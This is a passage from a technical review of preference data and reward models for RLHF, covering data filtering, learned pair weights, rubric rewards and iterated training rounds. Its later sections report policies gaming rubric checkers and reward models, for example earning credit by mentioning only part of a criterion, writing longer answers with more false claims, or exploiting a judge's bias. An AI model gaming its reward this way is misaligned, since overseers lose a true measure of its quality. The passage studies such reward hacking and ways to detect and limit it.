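Most of the improvement came from changing the sources. Filtering added 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one, even though the filtered set involved about a fifth as much training. One likely reason for the jump on Chat-Hard is OffsetBias, which makes up a tenth of the filtered set. It contains 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response reads well but has a specific error. But in the later single-dataset comparison for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model trained on OffsetBias alone averaged only 57.9%. Pairs that correct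 a particular weakness may be of little use to a model that hasn't learned anything else.

About 93% of the unfiltered set came from Magpie, a family of datasets whose prompts and responses all come from language models. The reward model ArmoRM had scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. Liu and colleagues ranked these pairs by the average of the two scores, then kept the top 30% in maths, the top 30% in programming and the top 10% of everything else. They also adjusted the scores by hand to favour responses from stronger models. Ranking by average ignores the gap between the two scores but may still favour close pairs, since a pair scored 0.20 and 0.16 ranks above one scored 0.20 and 0.10.

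Liu and colleagues selected safety pairs more directly by difficulty. An early version of their reward model already ranked the ordinary safety pairs correctly, so they dropped those. They then added pairs with adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. Using all of these pairs reduced the model's general performance more than it improved safety. Keeping only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss in general performance. The pairs that helped were therefore of intermediate difficulty, though the paper gives no scores for the separate steps.

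The advantage over the 700,000-pair mixture is much smaller outside RewardBench. FsfairX, which was trained on that mixture, scores 7.8 points below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench, but 1.8 points below it on average across the other six benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The two models also started from different versions of Llama. Overlap between training prompts and RewardBench doesn't seem to explain the high RewardBench scores, because they rose by about half a point when Liu and colleagues removed most of the overlapping prompts.

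### Forty million pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the Skywork team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The team kept 26 million after checking the labels in two stages.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair, including what a good answer would need and how much people might disagree. Human annotators then checked some of the labels, using search engines, language models and code execution where these helped. They labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all.

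In each round, the team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each test pair that the model ranked wrongly, the team added eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair that it ranked correctly with probability $p$, they added $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.55 meant four new pairs and 0.95 meant one. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had checked.

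This procedure selects pairs from areas that are hard for the model, but the annotators discarded any pair they couldn't decide between. In some of the discarded pairs, both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. The team therefore collected more hard pairs but removed many of the closest ones.

The second stage needed no human work. The team trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. The team kept a pair if its label matched the judgment of this model and of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels this filter kept and 92% of the labels the team reversed.

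The ablations used an earlier version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after the eight rounds of the first stage:

| Treatment of the labels | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering without human guidance, discarded pairs reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
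| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, discarded pairs reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data helped much more when people had guided the labelling. In the second stage, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the reward model over the starting data, while adding checked data continued to improve it.

The bottom two rows are also relevant to the disagreement over pairs with negative reward gaps, where a reward model prefers the rejected response. Qi and colleagues count such pairs as the hardest and keep them, while UltraMix drops them. Here, reversing the labels on the discarded pairs and putting them back added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Many of the discarded pairs were evidently useful once they were labeled correctly.

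After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, a preliminary 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. But those pairs came from the checked collection, so the result depends on that checking.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of label quality. The same annotators checked three sets of pairs with similar tasks and levels of controversy. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. With descriptions of what a good answer needs, it rose to 72.1, and with the full set of tools, it rose to 74.2. Reward models trained on the three sets before checking had differed by at most 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance, but the largest probably isn't.

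Benchmark pairs usually have a clear winner, so removing ambiguous training pairs may raise benchmark scores more than it improves a reward model's ability to choose between two good answers.

### Learning a weight for each pair

Developers can give each pair a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues learn the weights from a small target set of reliable pairs. They train the reward model to minimise $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training pair $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. They adjust the weights to reduce $L'$, the loss on the target set.

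Every weight starts at 1. The method trains the reward model for a short segment, typically 5% to 10% of a full run, and computes the metagradient, which is how much the target loss $L'$ would change per small increase in each weight during that segment. It then lowers the weights that increased the loss, raises those that reduced it, and continues with the next segment. At the end of a run, the method restarts the reward model from scratch with the new weights.

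A single training step shows what the metagradient measures. With learning rate $\alpha$, the step moves the parameters by $-\alpha\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla L'\cdot\nabla\ell_i.$$

A pair gains weight if its gradient points in the same general direction as the gradient of the target loss. In the last layer of a reward model, the product of the gradients for a training pair and a target pair $t$ is

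$$(1-\sigma(d_i))(1-\sigma(d_t))\;z_i\cdot z_t,$$

where $d$ is a pair's reward gap and $z$ is the difference between the representations of its two responses. The sign of $z_i\cdot z_t$ determines whether the training pair helps or harms. Its difficulty affects only the size of the effect, so a hard pair can gain or lose weight quickly. Driss and colleagues found that longer segments worked much better than single steps, so this formula is only a simplified picture of their method.

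They trained a reward model with 500 million parameters on 155,577 Arena votes. The target set was 6,796 pairs on science, maths and programming, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. On a separate test set of the same size, the loss fell from 0.663 with equal weights to 0.557 with learned weights. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the model trained with equal weights had learned very little about this domain.

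In a separate comparison with methods that keep only the most useful pairs, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578. The best of those methods reached 0.619 while keeping 90% of the data. Keeping only 10% worked badly. At that level, selection by one method, TracIn, raised the share of pairs in which the shorter response won from 40% to 81%.

Rescaling the rewards can also reduce the loss, so a lower loss doesn't always mean better ranking. Driss and colleagues also tested ranking by averaging the rewards for each chatbot's responses and comparing the resulting order with Arena's. When they learned the weights for this purpose, the median correlation over nine sets of held-out chatbots rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

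Votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users also lost weight relative to ordinary votes. Driss and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash label some of the response pairs, and its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human votes made results worse when all were weighted equally, but the combination worked best with learned weights. Reserving 250 reliable pairs as targets and training on the rest worked better than using all the reliable pairs for either purpose.

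Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but a simple formula based on text embeddings can predict them for new pairs. Weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. On a target set of expert questions, though, the weights sometimes began to overfit after the first few updates.

### Which comparisons vary difficulty

Among these studies, a small experiment by Liu and colleagues is the cleanest test of difficulty because it keeps the pairs and labels the same. It uses focal loss, which multiplies a pair's ordinary loss by $(1-\sigma(d))^\gamma$, where $\sigma(d)$ is the predicted chance that the chosen response wins and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training favours hard pairs. With $\gamma=1$, a pair with a 55% chance gets nine times the weight of one with a 95% chance. With the 27-billion-parameter model, focal loss raised the Chat-Hard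 and reasoning scores by 0.4 points each but lowered the ordinary chat score by 1.5 and the overall score by 0.2. Such small differences could be due to chance, and focal loss also gives more weight to wrong labels.

The other comparisons change something else, or several things together:

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | Weight on hard pairs | Pairs and labels |
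| Skywork-Reward's safety pairs | Difficulty and number of pairs | Source of the safety pairs |
| Annotation methods in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Label quality | Mix of tasks and controversy |
| Filtering in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Label quality, ambiguity and number of pairs | Original collection |
| Meta's 10% of helpfulness data | Source and labelling standard | Purpose of the reward model |
| Skywork-Reward against the 700,000-pair mixture | Source, difficulty, label quality and number of pairs | Base model |
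| UltraMix against TuluDPO | Source, tasks, difficulty and label quality | Base model and training settings |
| Learned weights | Influence of every pair, whatever the reason | Pairs and labels |

Driss and colleagues don't report whether close pairs ended up with more or less weight. Comparing the learned weights with the pairs' reward gaps, separately for human votes and Gemini labels, would show whether difficulty predicts how useful a pair is among pairs from the same source.

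## Ranking the best responses and the effect on the trained policy

A reward model can do well on a test set and still train a poor policy, because the policy does not depend equally on all of its rankings. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it wrote that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue almost the reverse. They hold that a reward model mainly needs to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. (This is not the team that studied diverging preferences.)

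Meta made its claim while explaining why its reward models were less accurate on similar responses, but gave no experimental evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem and a set of experiments.

### Where a trained policy puts its weight

The theorem concerns the policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Under this policy, each response's probability is its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a response with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0 increases by a factor of about 22,000.

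Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1. This is natural if quality is a percentile, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of what the starting policy writes. They also assume that the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but can't stretch or squeeze the scale. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the responses with reward $u$, the trained policy's expected quality is

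$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so every ranking error gets compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy puts 63% of its probability on the tenth of responses with the highest rewards and less than 0.01% on the tenth with the lowest. The table applies the formula to several kinds of error. Its second column gives accuracy on random pairs of responses from the starting policy.

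| Ranking error | Pairwise accuracy | Expected quality, $\beta = 0.1$ | Expected quality, $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the bottom tenth | 99% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order reversed within the top tenth | 99% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Order reversed within the top half | 75% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Worst 1% of responses ranked above all others | 98% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

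Reversing the order of the bottom tenth of responses changes the trained policy's expected quality by about a millionth when $\beta = 0.1$. Reversing the top tenth lowers it by 0.01 at the same $\beta$ and by 0.06 when $\beta = 0.02$, even though both errors have the same effect on pairwise accuracy.

A reversed top tenth also produces overoptimisation. As $\beta$ falls, expected quality climbs to about 0.93, then declines slightly towards 0.90, the true quality of the response that now ranks first. With a reversed top half, quality peaks at 0.63 and then falls towards 0.50, the average of the untrained policy. The size of the drop depends on how much of the top of the ranking is wrong, although Zhang and colleagues describe the win rate as collapsing when the top is wrong.

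The result does not depend on rewards being uniformly distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a policy with the same KL divergence also puts about 63% of its weight on the top tenth. A more restrictive assumption is that the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A reward model that favours long answers violates this assumption. Such errors can rank poor responses at the top, as in the last row of the table, a case Zhang and colleagues do not examine.

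### How far the policy trains

How much a reward model's accuracy on the best responses matters depends on how strongly training optimises the policy against it. Suppose one reward model can tell the top half of responses from the bottom half but orders each half at random. Another recognises the top tenth and ranks it correctly but orders everything else at random.

| What the reward model can rank | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
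|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Only the top half above the bottom half | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only the top tenth | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

With light training ($\beta = 1$), the coarse reward model delivers three quarters of the possible improvement and the specialist less than a third. The specialist overtakes it when $\beta$ falls to a little above 0.1. By then the policy has moved about as far from its starting point as picking the best of nine samples would move it. At $\beta = 0.02$, the shift is equivalent to picking the best of 49.

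Meta's view therefore suits a policy early in training, whose good and bad responses differ widely in quality, and Zhang and colleagues' view suits a policy that has trained for longer. But light training can't fully explain Meta's position, because Meta also trained Llama 2 on the highest-scoring of many samples, which depends on how well the reward model ranks the best responses. The last error in the first table helps explain Meta's claim. Ranking a terrible response above an excellent one is a mistake on a clearly different pair, and it does far more harm than confusing two responses in the top tenth. Meta's helpfulness model still disagreed with annotators on about a fifth of its most clearly different pairs, so it could have made many such mistakes.

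In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for reward models that make this mistake. When a developer picks the best of $N$ responses, the result depends mainly on the top $1/N$ of the scores. With 64 responses, nearly half the picks come from the top 1%. The researchers tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public data with 32 responses per prompt.

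In six of the 65 combinations, all involving Python programming, the responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With three of the reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 8 to 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. In the other 59 combinations, the top eighth were correct at least as often as average, so serious errors at the top of the ranking seem uncommon on such tasks.

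Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good as a measure taken only among the top responses at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. However, in a simulation by Gui and colleagues where the scores of poor responses varied most, picking by score did worse than picking at random, even though the ranking was 83% accurate. Their real tasks have right and wrong answers, so results on them provide little evidence about choosing between an excellent essay and a great one.

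Unusually large scores create another danger that the uniform model excludes. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of one in a million under the original policy and a reward of 10,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 100 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08, even if its other responses do not improve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen whenever a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true quality without limit. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A score with a fixed maximum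 avoids the problem of heavy tails.

### Why a policy can get stuck on good answers

The theorem describes the policy that training produces if it runs to the optimum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how the policy gets there. In the simplest version of their model, the rate at which training favours a response is its current probability multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

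Suppose a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the mediocre response exceeds it by 1.62 and the best one by 1.82. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.162 and 0.0018, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response about 89 times as fast as towards the best one. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre response, it improves very slowly. In Shang and colleagues' simulations with these rewards, lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 made the policy move straight to the best one.

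This supports the case for separating great responses from excellent ones, and even suggests that exaggerating the difference can help. But the researchers also prove that wrong rewards for responses the starting policy almost never writes have little effect over a limited period of training. An error among the very best responses might therefore not matter until the policy improves enough to produce them.

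They also propose a version of ranking accuracy that ignores an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gains from reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, which fits the idea that mistakes among low-scoring responses are mostly harmless. Even so, its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4.

### Good pairs are not always close pairs

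Two excellent responses can still differ in an important way, and by more than two mediocre ones do. On the percentile scale, responses at 0.99 and 0.91 are both very good but 0.08 apart, while responses at 0.51 and 0.50 are only 0.01 apart. A policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ puts less than 1% of its weight on responses between 0.45 and 0.55, so the theorem gives no reason to collect the second pair.

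Pairs of very good responses are also scarce. If a developer samples two responses from the starting policy, both fall in the top tenth only 1% of the time, so 5,000 pairs would include about 50 such pairs. After training with $\beta = 0.1$ and a perfect reward, both responses would fall in that same top tenth 40% of the time, which is one argument for collecting new pairs as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues instead took responses from stronger models at the start.

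### Grading criteria from good and great responses

Zhang and colleagues used a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, to keep the reward from depending on the stronger models' style. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each response against them, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

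To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added or changed criteria to capture how they differed. In one example, the prompt described a girl with fever, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and called it an emergency, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric required a mention of urgent imaging, which only one of them included. It also gave credit for naming other nerves the clot could affect. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

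The researchers compared rubrics refined on a pair of "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with rubrics refined on a pair of "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the longer version, GPT-4.1 repeated the refinement four times, each time using the two candidates that scored highest under the current rubric. The most varied set of candidates came from 16 leading models.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, with each set of rubrics. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model from the same family. HealthBench is a medical test that scores responses against criteria written by physicians. The last two columns show how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 chose the same response, for pairs written by the stronger chat model and for pairs written by the base model.

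| Responses used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger model's pairs | Accuracy, base model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
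| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs, 16 models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

One great pair led to a better policy than one good pair in every domain. Four great pairs did better still, and four varied pairs did best. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the original rubrics or with one refinement peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained with four varied pairs declined much later.

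The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues counted a tie as an error, so an accuracy of 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. If 30% of the pairs tied, for example, the rubric would have been right on 58% of the rest. Breaking two thirds of those ties at random would then raise accuracy to 50.3%, higher than any refinement achieved. The refinements must have added some information, because they produced better policies and random tie-breaking would not have, but the accuracy figures don't show how much.

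Rubrics that were more accurate on the stronger model's pairs also didn't always train better policies. The rubrics that trained the best policies were 1.3 points less accurate on those pairs than the rubrics refined on four great pairs from one model. With 1,000 prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the labels for measuring their accuracy and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. It filled all three roles so that disagreement between two models couldn't affect the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric passes on GPT-4.1's preferences, which people may not share. The rise in the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351 is better evidence of real improvement, as is a rise from 0.269 to 0.302 on PRBench, a finance test with expert-written criteria.

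None of the comparisons isolates the effect of how close the paired responses are in quality. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the quality gap within each pair, and the two Gemini models might produce pairs with different gaps. The four-pair rubrics also went through more rounds of refinement than the one-pair rubrics.

### The same idea with an ordinary reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of health responses labelled by GPT-4.1. They trained one version on 5,000 pairs written by the base policy, another on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on both sets.

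| Source of the pairs | Policy's win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Replacing the policy's own pairs with pairs of great responses made the results worse. Adding the great pairs to the policy's own raised the win rate by 4 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers conclude that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

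Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether pairs of excellent responses improve a reward model, and its result is discouraging. But the Gemini pairs differ from the policy's pairs in style as well as quality. The reward models also trained for ten passes over the data. Meta used one pass for Llama 2 because longer training led to overfitting, so a shorter run might have made better use of the great pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have succeeded using far more pairs from stronger models.

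Later work also favours rubrics over ordinary reward models. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubrics as the policy changes. Policies trained this way scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1, and 9.5 points higher than those trained with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), rubrics developed from pairs of responses also produced better policies than other rubrics. However, GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria in training and GPT-4.1 judged the results, and these closely related models probably share some preferences.

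### Finer criteria can separate responses without ranking them

*RuACT* (2026) tests more directly whether criteria that every response meets hide real differences. As in RightDiff's training, only differences within a group of eight responses matter, so a criterion that all eight meet has no effect. While a 4-billion-parameter model was training on medical questions, 36% of the criteria were met by all eight responses.

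When every response in a group met a given criterion, a separate judge still found differences in how well they met it in 71% of cases. *RuACT* splits such criteria into more specific ones and keeps those that only some of the responses meet. On new responses, this raised agreement between the reward and the judge's view of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the finer criteria separated the responses slightly more often, but agreement fell to 53.6%. Breaking ties is therefore not enough by itself, and even the unshuffled criteria raised agreement by only about 3 points.

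The effect on the policy was also modest. Across four medical and scientific tests, finer criteria alone raised the average score from 56.5% to 57.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.0% to 47.0% for a smaller one. One company's model checked the criteria during training and another company's model scored the final tests, which makes these gains more convincing than a win rate judged by the rubric's author.

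A low-quality rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In an experiment in *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 judge chose the right response 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a high-quality one and 49% with a low-quality one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality based partly on how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so some of this difference results from how the rubrics were rated.

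### How policies game written criteria

Zhang and colleagues describe explicit criteria as harder to game than an ordinary reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies can still game them in two ways. A policy can exploit mistakes by the model that checks responses against the criteria, or it can actually meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the criteria don't cover.

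To study mistakes in checking answers against criteria, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 training steps, they asked three frontier models whether the trained model deserved the credit it had newly gained on each criterion. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini checked the medical answers, the share of new credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

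The checker's mistakes followed a few patterns. It might accept a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, credit a claim that the response only implied, or accept a related topic in place of the specific fact. For example, if a criterion requires the dose of a medicine and how often to take it, a policy that learns to state only the dose may get full credit.

On the medical questions, even the policy trained with the stronger checker was preferred over its starting model only when the judges used the rubrics. Frontier models with the rubrics preferred the trained policy for 86% of prompts, but without them they preferred the starting model for 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete but 0.9 less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

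Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this comes from what the criteria cover. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could mislead. During training, answers grew longer and made more false claims, though the researchers note that they have shown only a correlation with the type of criteria.

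This also weakens the strongest evidence for refining rubrics on great pairs. In the diagnosis example, the added criteria gave credit for mentioning imaging and other nerves, and a policy could earn both points with an extra sentence. HealthBench can also reward such additions, since Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that 76% of its weight goes to including something. However, GPT-4.1 judged Zhang and colleagues' policies without seeing the rubrics and still preferred those trained with refined rubrics more often. One possible reason for the different outcomes is that Zhang and colleagues started from a model with much more room to improve.

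Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, scored a policy over 600 training steps with both GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge. On difficult health questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced a similar divergence by giving a judge a known bias, such as favoring answers that praise themselves.

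Ordinary reward models have the same weakness. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy could not rely on any single criterion. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50% to 57% on science questions and from 28% to 30% on health questions. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current responses led to worse results than ordinary training. A similar weighting method had helped slightly in the *RuACT* experiments, but those runs lasted only 200 steps. Criteria that separate the best responses may help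 at first, but the policy may learn to game them as training continues.

Leaving out criteria hardly changed the peak score, so doing so would help little if a developer could stop training at the peak. The training judge's score usually keeps rising past the peak, so it can't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the peak than using a panel of frontier models. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

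## Whether the gains last over repeated rounds of training

Once a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, a developer can stop training, or collect new comparisons and train again. In each new round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, annotators or a judge label them, and the developer retrains the reward model and then trains the policy against it. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an openly published recipe, adds each round's pairs to those from all earlier rounds.

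The usual argument for repeating the process is that the first reward model was trained on too few good responses. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low rewards, so it can become miscalibrated at high ones. New rounds add comparisons between high-reward responses, where errors do the most damage, but these pairs may also be closer in quality and harder to label.

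### Why pairs can get closer

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two samples then differ by 1.13 on average, and at that gap the better one has a 76% chance of winning a comparison. If training halves the standard deviation, the average gap falls to 0.56 and the chance of winning at that gap falls to 64%. Over all pairs, the share of correct labels falls from 72.5% to 63%.

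The texts may become more alike as well. If the distance between their representations also halves, the Fisher information in a label at the average gap falls by about 69%. Developers would then need more than three labels to get as much information as one label provided in the first round.

Training doesn't have to narrow the spread in quality, though. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and the reward is accurate, maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence raises average quality by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so two samples from the improved policy differ in quality as much as before, on average.

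The result is different when quality has a maximum, because the policy's responses cluster near it. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the average gap between two samples falls from 0.33 to 0.10. The gap should therefore shrink quickly on short factual questions, where the policy soon reaches the best possible answer, and more slowly on open-ended tasks. Real policies can also lose variety by getting stuck on one good response.

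### Anthropic's successive versions

In each round of training described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic trained the best policy it could, used it to collect comparisons from crowd workers, and mixed these with the existing data. It then trained a new reward model and policy instead of continuing to train the old ones.

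The helpfulness data came from three sources. The base pairs came mostly from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. A second set came from models that returned the highest-scoring of several samples, and the "online" set came from the policies trained in successive rounds. The final reward model, trained on all three, was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the base set, 70% on the second set and 67% on the online set. The average quality of the responses, as scored by the same model, was lowest in the base set and highest in the online set.

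The drop from 74% to 67% is about what one would expect if the spread of quality had shrunk by nearly 40%, assuming that quality is normally distributed and that a perfect reward model disagrees with the labels only when annotators make errors. A real reward model also makes mistakes, and it may have scored the newer responses less accurately, so the spread could have shrunk by less.

Anthropic also tested whether training on the newer pairs helped. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 base pairs and another on the same total, with roughly 15,000 pairs from each of three sources. It then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model, even though two thirds of the mixture came from the sources with harder pairs.

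This is good evidence for collecting new data but weaker evidence for collecting close pairs. The newer pairs contained better responses, and more varied ones because they came from several kinds of model. Either difference could explain the result. Even after the extra rounds, crowd workers' ratings of the online policies didn't match the reward model's predictions, and Anthropic attributes much of the mismatch to the change in what the policies wrote.

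### The five versions of Llama 2

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 pairs to 249,356. It trained five versions of the chat model and collected new comparisons from the latest one before each new round of tuning. Over successive batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell.

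Meta attributes the change to the model's improvement, which made it harder for annotators to choose between two good responses. However, Meta had also told annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Harder prompts could narrow or widen the gaps, because two capable answers to a difficult question might look equally convincing to an annotator, or one might fail completely.

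Llama 2 also provides the best-known example of a skill lost between versions. Through version 3, Meta trained each version only on the highest-scoring samples from the one before it. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It says this dealt with the problem but gives no figures.

The developers trained the policy to imitate those samples, so the episode shows that a policy can forget when old responses are discarded. It does not establish whether a reward model also forgets when old comparisons are discarded.

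### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to test whether the gains last over repeated rounds of training. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, the previous round's policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled which response was better. They used these labels to train reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, and the gold model scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions during training.

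After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. When training drew on data or reward models from four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same divergence. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round. Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The policies in the simulation diverged unusually far, since Anthropic's runs typically stayed below a divergence of 100.

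Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of combining the comparisons:

| Training pairs in round four | Number of pairs | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from all four rounds | 4,000 | Highest, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |
| A sample drawn equally from all four rounds | 1,000 | Lower |
| The latest round only | 1,000 | Slightly lower again |

The researchers conclude that developers should keep all the data, but most of the benefit may have come from having more of it, since the method that kept everything had four times as many pairs. The bottom two rows have equal totals, so they are a better test of whether old pairs are useful in themselves. The difference there was slight, and it is uncertain because the latest-only setting ran with four random seeds instead of the usual eight.

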